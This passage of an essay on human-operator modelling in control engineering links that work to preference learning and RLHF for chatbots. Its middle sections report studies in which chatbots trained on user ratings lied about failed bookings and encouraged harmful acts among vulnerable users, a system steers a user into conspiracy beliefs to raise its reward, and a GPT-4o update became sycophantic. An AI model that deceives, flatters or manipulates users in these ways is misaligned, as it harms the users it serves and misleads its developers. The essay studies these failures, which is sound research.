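When the remnant has twice the power of the forcing function, the operator seems to ignore the error completely. With no forcing function, the stick movements cause all of the error, so $e = -Y_c\,c$ and the estimate is $-1/Y_c$, whatever rule the operator follows. A longer recording only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong estimate. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in measuring pilots.

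*Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records* (Wingrove, 1971) demonstrated the error with a simulated pilot whose formula was known. With a moderate outside disturbance, three estimation methods all came close to the true formula. When the pilot's own noise was the only disturbance in the loop, the estimates shifted towards the inverse of the aircraft's formula.

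### Test signals

The remedy is to compare both recordings with a signal that the engineers add themselves. Multiplying $e$ and $c$ by the forcing function before averaging removes every term that contains the remnant:

$$\frac{\Phi_{ic}}{\Phi_{ie}} = \frac{Y_p\Phi_{ii}/(1+Y_pY_c)}{\Phi_{ii}/(1+Y_pY_c)} = Y_p$$

With enough data, this ratio gives the right answer however noisy the operator is.

As in the remnant experiments, the engineers must know the signal exactly, but the operator must not be able to predict it. Suppose the operator detects a pattern, and anticipation adds half of $i$ to the stick movement in the example above. The ratio becomes $(2+0.5)/(1-0.5) = 5$, so the operator's response to the error seems two and a half times as strong as it is. McRuer and Krendel also recommend a signal that covers all the frequencies at which the person and machine respond and resembles something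 real, such as turbulence.

One test signal isn't enough to separate an operator's responses to two inputs. Wingrove analysed recordings of a pilot who used a single control to hold both the pitch and altitude of a simulated jet transport. At any one frequency, a single disturbance would produce pitch and altitude errors in a fixed proportion. If the two errors were always equal, and the stick moved three times as far as either, the pilot's gains on pitch and altitude might be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. The experimenters had therefore added eight sine waves to the pitch loop and seven others, at frequencies in between, to the altitude loop. Mulder and colleagues point out that pursuit tracking, in which the operator also sees the target and the machine's output separately, needs two independent signals for the same reason. Until recently, researchers studying pursuit tracking had hardly ever used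 two.

Engineers can sometimes do without a test signal if the operator's present noise is unrelated to earlier noise. The error that the operator is responding to now appeared a fraction of a second ago, so it can contain only earlier noise. An estimate that allows for this delay then has little bias. Wingrove found less bias when the noise was less persistent, when the delay was longer, and when the assumed formula had the same form as the true one.

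A strong assumption can produce an answer where the data alone would not. In a formation-flying simulation with almost no outside disturbance, the aircraft's roll angle and sideways position were perfectly correlated, so Wingrove's two more general methods could not separate the pilot's responses to them. The method that assumed a specific formula gave an answer that correctly predicted the two frequencies at which the recordings oscillated most. But without a test signal, Wingrove could not check the two responses independently.

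### When the machine adapts too

The machines in these experiments followed fixed formulas. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, paired people with a machine that was adjusting its own behaviour. In each of three online experiments, 20 people moved a cursor to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's position $h$ and on a hidden number $m$ that the machine controlled:

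$$c_H = \tfrac12h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

If the machine stays at $m = -0.2$, the bar is shortest at $h = -0.2$. If the machine instantly copies the person, so that $m = h$, the formula becomes $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, and the bar is shortest at $h = 0.2$.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ at seven speeds, from not at all to instantly. As the speed increased, people's typical position moved from around the first of these values to around the second, although their goal stayed the same. An observer who inferred people's preferences from their position would have concluded that they preferred one side of the screen when the machine was slow and the other side when it was fast.

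In the second experiment, the machine ran pairs of trials that differed only in a test signal, a small constant added to $m$. It estimated how people responded by dividing the change in the person's position by the change in the machine's. These estimates did not differ significantly from the theoretical values, although a test with 20 people could miss a modest difference.

In the third experiment, the machine used perturbations to steer people. It varied how strongly it reacted to them, measured the effect on its own cost, and kept adjusting in the direction that lowered this cost, without estimating what people wanted. By the last round, people's typical position was close to 0, which was best for the machine. They were still choosing well given how the machine behaved, since the bar is shortest at $h = 0$ when $m = 5h/11$. But by the formula, their cost there is 0.096, compared with 0.08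 when the machine copies them.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, ran similar games with 30 people per version and found that the display also affected how people played. Some people saw only their current cost, while others saw a map of the costs at nearby positions. Those with the map ended up closer to the best position against a machine that stays still. This may be because the costs on the map were calculated as if the machine's current action were fixed.

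These results complicate attempts to learn a person's costs while helping them. In 2026, *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* described a robot that estimates a person's costs while assisting their wrist movements. For a representative participant, the estimate rose from its starting value and settled in about 20 seconds. The stable estimate shows that the person and robot had reached a stable arrangement, but the person might behave as if they had different costs when working alone.

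### The same equations for a chatbot

The tracking equations can describe a conversation exactly if the relationships in it are linear and stay the same. Let $a$ be how flattering a chatbot is and $r$ how warmly a user responds. Suppose the chatbot flatters warm users more, and warmth depends on both flattery and the user's mood $n$:

$$a = i + g\,r, \qquad r = k\,a + n$$

Here $i$ is any variation in flattery that the developer adds. These are the equations from the tracking task, with $k$ in place of $Y_p$ and $-g$ in place of $Y_c$. Suppose $g$ is 1 and flattery has no effect on users, so $k$ is 0. If the developer adds no variation, flattery and warmth always rise and fall together, and the estimate of $k$ is 1, as if each unit of flattery produced one unit of warmth. If the added variation has the same power as the variation in mood, the estimate falls to 0.5. Comparing both flattery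 and warmth with $i$ gives the correct estimate, 0.

The parallel is looser for comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model accounts for which two responses the person saw, so a system can use earlier answers to choose the next pair without biasing the result. But this holds only if the model is right and each error is independent of the last, much as Wingrove's methods worked best when the noise was uncorrelated over time. If someone is in a generous mood all afternoon, their mood affects their early ratings, which influence what the chatbot shows them later, and it also affects how they rate those later responses, so the result is biased again.

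### When the machine changes what people want

The engineers' remedy assumes that the operator follows the same rule throughout the measurement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers machines that can change the preferences they are trying to satisfy. In one example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. At first Bob would give this a reward of −100, but seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives it 100. If the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at the time, three showings total 100 (−100 + 100 + 100), so it does best by converting him. If it uses only his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but it would also keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them.

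Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each definition either encouraged some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system could only do nothing. A test signal could show how the system changes Bob, but accurate measurements of what he wants would still differ before and after the change.

### Training on users' reactions

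*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn from ratings by simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot's booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, and after training it often told them that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do harmful things such as abusing drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

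Other language models simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to have these weaknesses. The experiments show what training can do with such ratings, but not how often real people would give them. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, often showed little change in the manipulative models. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

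OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more eager to please users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

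Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It later promised to let testers' judgements of this kind block a release even when the numbers look good.

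The GPT-4o case is only loosely analogous to the tracking error. An A/B test that assigns versions at random is a kind of test signal, and this one may have measured users' immediate reactions correctly. The mistake was to treat those reactions as good evidence that the update was an improvement. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

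### How much do preferences contribute to sycophancy?

Even a small bias in people's comparisons can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the standard training objective, whose ideal solution reweights each response by its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp(\lambda\,r(y))$$

$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before this training, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours responses with higher reward. Suppose annotators prefer, 55% of the time, an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. A model that agreed half of the time before training would then agree 55% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 73% with $\lambda = 5$ and 88% with $\lambda = 10$. In experiments, Shapira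 and colleagues found that such gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

The bias in real comparisons seems small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

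Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The preference stage increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After the previous stage, fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

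This is good evidence against blaming preference data for most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about the effects of repeated training on live ratings, because the developers used fixed datasets. Fine-tuning examples can also come from older models, so some of the sycophancy could have come from an earlier round of preference training.

### Randomised and held-out questions

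In preference learning, the closest counterpart to a forcing function is a random choice of what to show people, made independently of their past behavior. For example, a developer could vary the tone of a small share of answers at random and compare the ratings. Users shouldn't be able to tell which answers are part of the test, or their ratings may reflect what they think of the test instead of the answer.

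The variation also has to last long enough to reveal slow effects, just as engineers' signals have to include low frequencies. Changing the tone of single answers measures only immediate reactions. To learn whether months of flattery make people dependent on a chatbot, a developer would have to give different people different versions for months, which would be hard to justify if the developer expected one version to harm its users.

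Separating two preferences again requires two kinds of variation. Suppose people value both agreement and correctness, and an answer's total value is the sum of the two. When a user's belief is false, the agreeable answer is wrong, so comparisons measure only the value of agreement minus the value of correctness. A difference of 0.2 could mean 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.2 and 0. When the user is right, the agreeable answer is correct, so comparisons measure the sum of the two values. If the sum is 1.4 and the difference is 0.2, the values must be 0.8 and 0.6.

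Held-out questions, which the developer never uses for training, can show whether a model has learned to please its raters without getting better. It helps if the people who answer them have not been using the system, because the system can't have influenced their judgements. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users would pass this check unless the questions included the background details it used to recognise those users.

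## Where did the operator models stop working?

Engineers could measure operators precisely because they controlled the target, the machine and the choice of subject, but each control limits where the results apply. McRuer and Krendel listed the conditions. The target must look random, with statistics that stay the same throughout the run, and the machine must not change. The operator's average behaviour must be steady, which in practice meant using a trained, motivated person who gave the task full attention. Engineers must average over at least 5 to 10 seconds, because the operator's gain and delay fluctuate from moment to moment. The linear rule must also explain a usefully large part of the behaviour, and there must be nothing more important in the remnant.

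McRuer and Krendel thought that flying usually met these conditions, except in emergencies. They wrote in 1974 that, for most practical purposes, no critical research on the model remained to be done. In 2017, Mulder and colleagues came close to the opposite view when they wrote that the field could model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". A compensatory tracking task resembles holding an aircraft level in gusty air, but not driving with the next bend in view.

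### When people can see what is coming

Krendel and McRuer had offered a theory of these differences in 1960, which they called the successive organisation of perception. It describes three ways of controlling a machine. In compensatory control, people respond only to the present error, like a driver in dense fog who follows the edge of the road. In pursuit control, they also respond directly to the target. In precognitive control, they carry out a practised sequence with little or no feedback, as an experienced driver does when overtaking. People can also move back towards compensatory control, as in McRuer and Krendel's example of a very drunk driver edging along the kerb.

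A pursuit display makes the second kind of control possible by showing the target and the machine's output separately. The operator can then add a feedforward response $Y_i$, which acts on the target itself, to the usual response $Y_p$ to the error. The error becomes

$$e = \frac{1 - Y_cY_i}{1 + Y_cY_p}\; i$$

where $i$ is the target's movement and $Y_c$ the machine. If $Y_i$ is exactly $1/Y_c$, the operator cancels the machine's response and the error disappears. If $Y_cY_i$ is 0.9, the error is a tenth of what feedback alone would leave. The denominator hasn't changed, so the loop is no closer to instability. In compensatory tracking, an operator can reduce the error only by tightening the loop, and the delay limits how far that can go. Feedforward avoids the limit.

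An engineer's choice of display does not determine how people will use it. On a position machine, people did better with a pursuit display for targets moving at 1 to 10 radians per second. On a rate machine, the display made little difference, and in one experiment the operators hardly used feedforward. People may also start to anticipate on a compensatory display if they recognise a pattern in the target.

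Preview gives people still more choice. In a Delft University of Technology experiment that Mulder and colleagues describe, operators could see one second of the target's future path. The model that fitted their behaviour has two responses. One uses a far viewpoint, typically 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, and handles the target's slower movements. The operator smooths the path at this point and compares it with the machine's present position:

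$$e^* = \frac{K_f}{1+T_f s}\, i(t+\tau_f) - m(t)$$

Here $\tau_f$ is the look-ahead time, $T_f$ the amount of smoothing, $m$ the machine's output, and $K_f$ how much of the target's movement the person tries to follow. The person then responds to $e^*$ as they would to an ordinary error. The second response uses a near viewpoint, typically 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead, and improves tracking of fast movements. Some people don't use this response. At 20 metres per second, a look-ahead of 0.6 to 2 seconds would be 12 to 40 metres of road. However, the measurements come from tracking tasks, and researchers were still extending the model to driving.

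When $K_f$ is 1 and both times are zero, $e^*$ is the ordinary error, so the new model includes compensatory tracking as a special case. That is a good sign, and the model's parameters have a clear physical meaning. But Mulder and colleagues point out that infinitely many ways of weighting the path ahead would produce the same stick movements. So even when the goal is known, the recordings don't show exactly what the person was looking at.

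Recognising a pattern in a target's movement can help people track it as much as seeing its path. One study compared targets made of two, three or four sine waves. In the harmonic targets, the waves combined into a pattern that people could learn, while in the others they didn't. A linear model predicted the same performance on both, but people did distinctly better on the harmonic targets, and their feedforward delay was close to zero. In another experiment, twelve people followed targets moving at constant speed. Most responded to the target with a delay, but four showed no delay or seemed to act ahead of it.

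These people may care about error no more than anyone else and simply know what comes next. An observer who assumed compensatory control would misread them, because under that assumption only an improbably short delay or an extreme dislike of error could explain such small errors and a hand that moves as early as the target does.

This is also why a better fixed formula may not be enough. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) argue in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* that skilled operators learn the probabilities of the task, such as how likely the target is to turn, and that no single linear rule with constant coefficients can describe how they then behave.

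### Learning a machine, and noticing that it has changed

People take a long time to reach the steady behaviour that the models require. Mulder and colleagues report a flight simulator experiment with 24 people who had never done the task. One group trained for 100 runs with the simulator standing still and then did 75 runs with it moving, while the other group did the reverse. Their responses to the error were still growing stronger after 75 runs. When the first group switched to the moving simulator, they learned to use the motion at essentially the same rate as the beginners who had started with it, so their earlier practice had not taught them that part of the skill.

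Someone inferring goals from these recordings would mistake a change in skill for a change in preferences. For instance, if practice raised a person's gain $K$ from 2 to 4, the analyst who ignored the delay and inferred an effort weight of $1/K^2$ would conclude that the person's dislike of effort had fallen from 0.25 to 0.06.

Sudden changes are harder to model. McRuer and Krendel report that when only the machine's gain changes, people bring the error back to its earlier level in about a second. When a position machine becomes an acceleration machine, people also notice and begin to correct within about a second, but oscillations lasting 6 to 20 seconds are common. In the formulas, the operator had been integrating the error and the new machine integrates twice, so the loop lags by three quarters of a cycle even before the reaction delay is added. No gain makes such a loop stable, so the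 person has to find a new rule while the machine is swinging. An average over 10 seconds would mix the old rule, the search and the new rule into a formula that the person never followed.

People notice a change in a machine faster when they think they are controlling it. Terenzi, Zaal and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, describe an experiment by Laurence Young in which people pressed a button when the machine changed. Those who were controlling it took 1.30 seconds on average. Those who believed they were in control, but held a stick that did nothing, took 1.50 seconds, and those who only watched took 3.74 seconds. Terenzi and colleagues think the observers lacked an internal model of the machine. If the same holds outside tracking tasks, people who compare video clips of a robot may be slower than the person controlling it to notice that something is wrong, though nobody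 in this experiment was judging quality.

Newer methods try to follow the operator through the change. Mulder and colleagues show an example in which the machine went from

$$\frac{90}{s(s+6)} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{30}{s(s+0.2)}$$

over a few seconds. For most of the relevant frequencies, this turns a rate machine into an acceleration machine. A Kalman filter, the algorithm that the optimal control model uses for the operator's own estimates, estimated the person's gains at each moment. As theory predicts, the response to the error weakened and the response to its speed strengthened. But the changes came later than the best possible adjustment would have, they differed between the three runs, and the gains also wandered at times when nothing about the machine had changed. Some of that wandering may come from the filter, since Terenzi and colleagues note that such filters can be unreliable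 just after a sudden change.

Terenzi and colleagues tried to predict the adaptation instead of tracking it. Their simulated operator uses the crossover model as an internal reference for how the control loop should behave. When the machine's movement differs from this reference, the operator adjusts its gains towards values that would remove the difference. Ten people then used a pursuit display to control a machine whose dynamics changed twice. The model accurately captured the change from rate-like to acceleration-like dynamics, but it always adapted too slowly to the reverse change. A likely reason is that the old control rule still works tolerably on the easier machine, so the differences that drive the model's adaptation are small. People adapted anyway, perhaps because they noticed that they no longer had to work so hard.

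Patel (2024), in *Pilot's Detection of Change in Aircraft Dynamics*, notes that only a few experiments have identified pilot models for aircraft whose dynamics change, and that most work has focused on elaborate models rather than on what prompts a pilot to adapt. *Stochastic Description of Dynamical Traps in Human Control* (2025) proposes that people switch at random between active control and disengagement, with a probability that depends on how urgently they need to act. This would describe mathematically the pilots who wait until the aircraft has drifted past some limit, but the paper is theoretical and takes the urgency as given.

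Other recent work still assumes a fixed operator. *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (2026) treats the pilot's parameters as constant, and *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) fitted a fixed linear formula to a person steering the orientation of a group of objects. The fit was 69% on the data used to choose the formula and 66% on new data, which the researchers considered moderate but good enough to capture the main behaviour. They left one component of the error out of the model because they knew from the task that the operator did not care about it. Someone trying to learn the operator's goal would have had to discover this.

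### When the pilot and the aircraft oscillate together

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's efforts to steady the aircraft keep it swinging or make the swings grow. The aircraft may be stable if the pilot lets go. The crossover model can explain the simplest cases, in which the combined lag of the pilot and aircraft uses up the phase margin. It helps much less when the aircraft's behaviour depends on how hard the pilot works the controls.

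A limit on the speed of the control surfaces has this effect. Suppose the pilot and flight computer command a surface to move as a sine wave of size $A$ and frequency $\omega$. The fastest part of the wave needs a speed of $A\omega$. If the surface can manage only a much lower speed $R$, it moves at that speed all the time, chasing the command, and it reverses only when the command crosses its position. The surface then lags the command by

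$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}\right)$$

When the command needs twice the speed available, the control surface lags by 38 degrees. McRuer and Krendel's fitted loop for a rate machine had a phase margin of 41 degrees. The surface also moves less than the pilot wants. A pilot who pushes harder to restore the usual crossover frequency has only about 3 degrees of margin left, and pushing harder also raises $A$, which increases the lag. Their acceleration loop had a margin of 29 degrees, so at this lag the oscillation would already be growing. Gentle flying never reaches the speed limit, so an aircraft can pass many test flights and then become uncontrollable when a pilot reacts sharply.

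In April 1992, the pilot of a prototype YF-22 fighter raised the landing gear during a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base, which suddenly changed how the flight control system responded to the stick. The nose began to pitch up and down, and soon the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. After several swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot survived.

McRuer later chaired a US National Research Council committee on the problem, which published *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* in 1997. The committee divided the oscillations into three kinds: those that linear models explain, those that involve speed limits, and those in which the aircraft or the pilot's behaviour changes abruptly. It also objected to the habit of blaming such accidents on pilot error. The pilot's movements contribute to the oscillation, but the committee thought that in the most severe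 cases the aircraft's response had misled the pilot into making them.

A recording of only the stick movements would support the verdict of pilot error, because it would show large movements that made matters worse. Someone reading it might even infer that the pilot wanted the aircraft to pitch. But the same movements would have been reasonable if the control surfaces had kept up with the stick.

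### Kleinman's step into economics

When Kleinman proposed applying the optimal control model to economic decisions, he worked out which parts would carry over. He thought the basic assumption that an experienced person does as well as their limits allow would still hold, but most of the limits would be different. The important delay in an aircraft is in the pilot's nervous system, whereas a policymaker waits months for statistics, so thinking time is negligible by comparison. Muscle lag has no obvious counterpart, but the penalty on fast stick movements could represent the public objections that may keep a government from changing a tax quickly. Observation noise might represent errors in the person's understanding of the economy instead of errors in reading a display.

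The timing of the task also changes. Kleinman expected policymakers to gather information for a long time, make a decision, and then wait to see what happened. He noted that people steer submarines and supertankers in much the same way. Continuous tracking might therefore be a poor guide to how policymakers behave, and he left open whether people behave similarly when the time between observations is so long. Some economic choices are also yes-or-no, such as whether to raise taxes at all. The model would need one penalty for acting wrongly and another for failing to act in these cases.

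He therefore said that applying the model would require a small, well-defined economic system with known disturbances, a record of what the person had been shown and what they did in response, and enough data to estimate the new limits and the person's aims. He suggested starting with the daily adjustment of a commodity price rather than the management of a large firm. He also warned that the result would be normative, meaning it would describe what an experienced person should do.

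Researchers used the noisy-rational formula to extend reward learning from robot paths to essays and conversations without making any such list. Kleinman needed his list because his model can't produce a prediction without equations for the economy. The noisy-rational formula runs on any data, so researchers get less warning when they apply it outside the conditions in which it was tested.

### Learning from people who are still learning

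Several researchers have tried to infer rewards from people or programs that are still learning. In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Alexis Jacq and colleagues assumed that each new version of a learner's behaviour moves towards the actions that had turned out better under the previous version. The direction of change is then evidence about the reward, even while the behaviour is poor. In their experiments, an observer trained on the inferred reward could outperform the learner it had watched. The learners were algorithms, which improve more dependably than people. A person's behaviour may also change because they are tired or bored.

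In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a machine that helps someone who is still learning what they like. The person repeatedly chooses among options and experiences the rewards, while the machine sees only the choices. Suppose option A gives a reward 80% of the time and option B 40%, and the person stays with an option after a reward and switches otherwise. They will choose A in 75% of rounds. A noisy-rational observer learns only that A is better and treats the other 25% of choices as slips, though each was a response to the previous round's result. An observer who knows the person's rule can learn both reward rates, because the person repeats A 80% of the time and B 40% of the time. Chan and colleagues found that people who learn better alone do not always do better with help, because the machine can infer more from the choices of a less efficient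 learner.

Both methods need the right model of how the person learns, much as Terenzi and colleagues' model needed the right rule for adaptation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models a person whose estimate of the reward gradually approaches the truth, and it has the same requirement.

Raters can change their standards while they work. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers grade the outputs of language models. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they saw kinds of mistakes they had not thought of. Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but the study suggests that a rater's first hundred answers and last hundred may not come from the same reward function, even if nothing has tried to influence the rater.

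One general remedy is to allow for change without specifying its cause. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) simulated a controller that infers how much each operator relies on vision and on the sense of limb position, then adjusts the machine to suit. When the operators stayed the same, the benefit was 0.92 on the paper's scale. The researchers then reversed each operator's reliance after 60 seconds. A controller that assumed no change kept its first estimate, and the benefit fell to 0.06. Allowing for a small amount of drift restored the benefit to between 0.91 and 0.96. The operators were all synthetic, with 200 in each condition, so the experiment tests the inference method rather than people.

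Drift has a large effect even in a simple case. Suppose an observer is choosing between two descriptions of a person, and each observation favours the true one by 3 to 1. After 20 observations the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1. If the person then changes, it takes another 20 observations just to return to even odds. If the observer instead assumes a 1% chance that the person changes before each observation, the odds level off at about 200 to 1, and four observations after a change are enough to favour the new description. But the observer can then never be more certain than about 200 to 1, even about someone who hasn't changed.

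### What would the conditions be for a rater?

Theorists in reward learning usually do state their assumptions. Cao and colleagues' results, for example, require an observer who knows $\beta$ and the discount on future rewards. These are conditions on the mathematics. McRuer and Krendel's conditions were about the experiment, and an engineer could check whether a task met them before using the model. The Bradley-Terry loss has no established equivalent of "a trained operator, an unchanging machine and at least 5 to 10 seconds". A rough translation might look like this:

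| Condition for the operator | Possible condition for the rater |
|---|---|
| A random-looking target with steady statistics | The mix of questions stays the same, and raters can't guess which answer the developer expects |
| An unchanging machine | The instructions, the interface and the kind of response stay the same |
| Training and full attention | Raters have settled on a standard and read both responses |
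| At least 5 to 10 seconds of data | Each person answers enough questions to estimate their reliability |

Developers often deliberately break the second condition by collecting new comparisons as the language model improves. Raters who reliably spotted obvious mistakes may be much less reliable when both responses are long and nearly right. If so, a $\beta$ fitted to the first batch of comparisons would be too high for the second.

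The third condition is easier to check. A developer could mix some of the first day's questions into later sessions and compare the answers. Changes mostly in one direction would suggest a new standard, since random slips would change answers in both directions.

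## How much does a wrong human model cost, and does a richer one help?

The crossover model is wrong far from the crossover frequency, but control engineers could still use it because errors there barely change how the whole loop behaves.

### Why a crude operator model was good enough

Write $L$ for $Y_pY_c$, the effect of one trip around the loop. The machine's output is then $L/(1+L)$ times the target's movement. If an engineer's model has $L$ wrong by a small fraction $\delta$, the predicted output is wrong by about

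$$\frac{L}{(1+L)^2}\,\delta$$

as a fraction of the target's movement. This is small when $L$ is very large and also when it is very small. Take the fitted loop for a rate machine, with a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, and suppose that the model's gain is off by 10%.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Loop gain | Error in the predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 10 | 1% |
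| 4.75 | 1 | 20% |
| 47.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

For slow movements, feedback makes up for an inaccurate operator model. An operator who responds more weakly than the model predicts leaves a little more error, sees it, and corrects most of it. For very fast movements, the operator has little effect on the machine. The model therefore has to be accurate only near the crossover frequency, where people also vary least.

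This is why one number can stand for all the operator's lags. At 4 radians per second, a muscle lag of 0.1 seconds shifts a wave by 22 degrees and a pure delay of 0.1 seconds shifts it by 23, so an engineer can swap one for the other. At 20 radians per second the shifts are 63 and 115 degrees, but the loop gain there is only about a quarter, so the difference matters less. The approximation is riskier on an unstable machine, because the operator can lose control when the gain is too low as well as when it is too high, and small extra lags narrow the range between those limits.

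Feedback makes very different operators produce almost the same output, which helps anyone predicting the output but hinders anyone trying to learn about the operator. Suppose the engineer records only the target and the machine's output and infers $L$ from them. At 0.475 radians per second, a 1% error in the recorded output becomes a 10% error in $L$. Engineers could reduce the problem by recording the stick as well. But a preference learner who has recorded every action still has to infer the goal from them, and many goals may lead to nearly the same actions.

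### Simulated people with known biases

The harm from a wrong human model is hard to measure with real people, because researchers can't assign someone a bias and usually have no record of what the person wanted. So in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people instead. They started from the Bellman equation, a standard planning rule that values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. They then changed one part of the rule at a time to produce simulated people who planned only a few steps ahead, expected good luck, overestimated their control over chance events, or felt losses more strongly than gains.

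The main tests used 20 random environments with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. Each observer updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Observers that assumed noisy rationality, with a $\beta$ of 10, did much worse than observers that modelled the bias correctly. They could do worse than an observer that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

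Watching someone can leave an observer worse off. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to the nearer of two rewards because they can't see the other one. The observer knows that one reward is better by 1 and starts with even odds on which. If the observer assumes the person can see both, then with $\beta = 10$ the walk multiplies the odds in favour of the near reward by about 22,000. But the person would have walked there whichever reward was better, so the odds should have stayed even.

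Chan and colleagues found that approximate knowledge of the bias helped a lot. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

The tracking task gives a similar result. Suppose again that white noise pushes the dot around on a rate machine. An operator with a delay of 0.2 seconds who cares only about the error does best with a gain of 3.7. An observer who allows for a dislike of effort, with weight $\rho$, and assumes a delay $\tau$ will expect the operator to choose the gain $K$ that minimises

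$$\frac{(1+\rho K^2)(1+\sin K\tau)}{K\cos K\tau}$$

and will infer whichever $\rho$ makes 3.7 the best choice.

| Delay the observer assumes | Inferred dislike of effort (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.073 |
| 0.15 s | 0.015 |
| 0.20 s | 0 |
| 0.25 s | −0.015 |

Including the operator's delay in the model removes about four fifths of the error, even if the assumed delay is wrong by a quarter. If the assumed delay is too long, the operator seems to enjoy moving the stick.

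Biased behaviour can also reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that placed different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50% for three-step drivers, but only 25%, no better than guessing, for seven-step drivers. An observer who misjudged the planning distance might lose this advantage, so the result applies more to an ideal observer than to current methods.

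### The wrong list of options

The noisy-rational formula also requires a list of the options the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

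Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong human model by simulating people showing a robot how to cross four grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from their own list, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different list. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right list, so a negative value means that the mistake happened to help.

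| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best route is on | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Both lists | 0.04 |
| Adds options | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Both lists | −0.001 |
| Adds options | The robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | The robot's list only | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually made no difference to how well the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In the example that Freedman and colleagues describe, the person had only poor routes available and chose the least bad. Every other route on the robot's list was better, so the person seemed to have deliberately picked the longest route with the most lava, and the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

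Realistic habits can cause the same problem. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as many people might if told that a square was "the goal". The robot also considered a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava, and it inferred a preference from the person not choosing that route. The regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because leaving out options the person really had makes the worst reversals possible. That seems sensible, but a longer list will often contain more near copies of the same path, which distort the usual formula.

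Comparisons have an advantage here because the researcher knows which two responses were on the screen. But an annotator who read only the opening paragraphs was in effect choosing between two shorter responses.

### Can a small error in the model ruin the reward?

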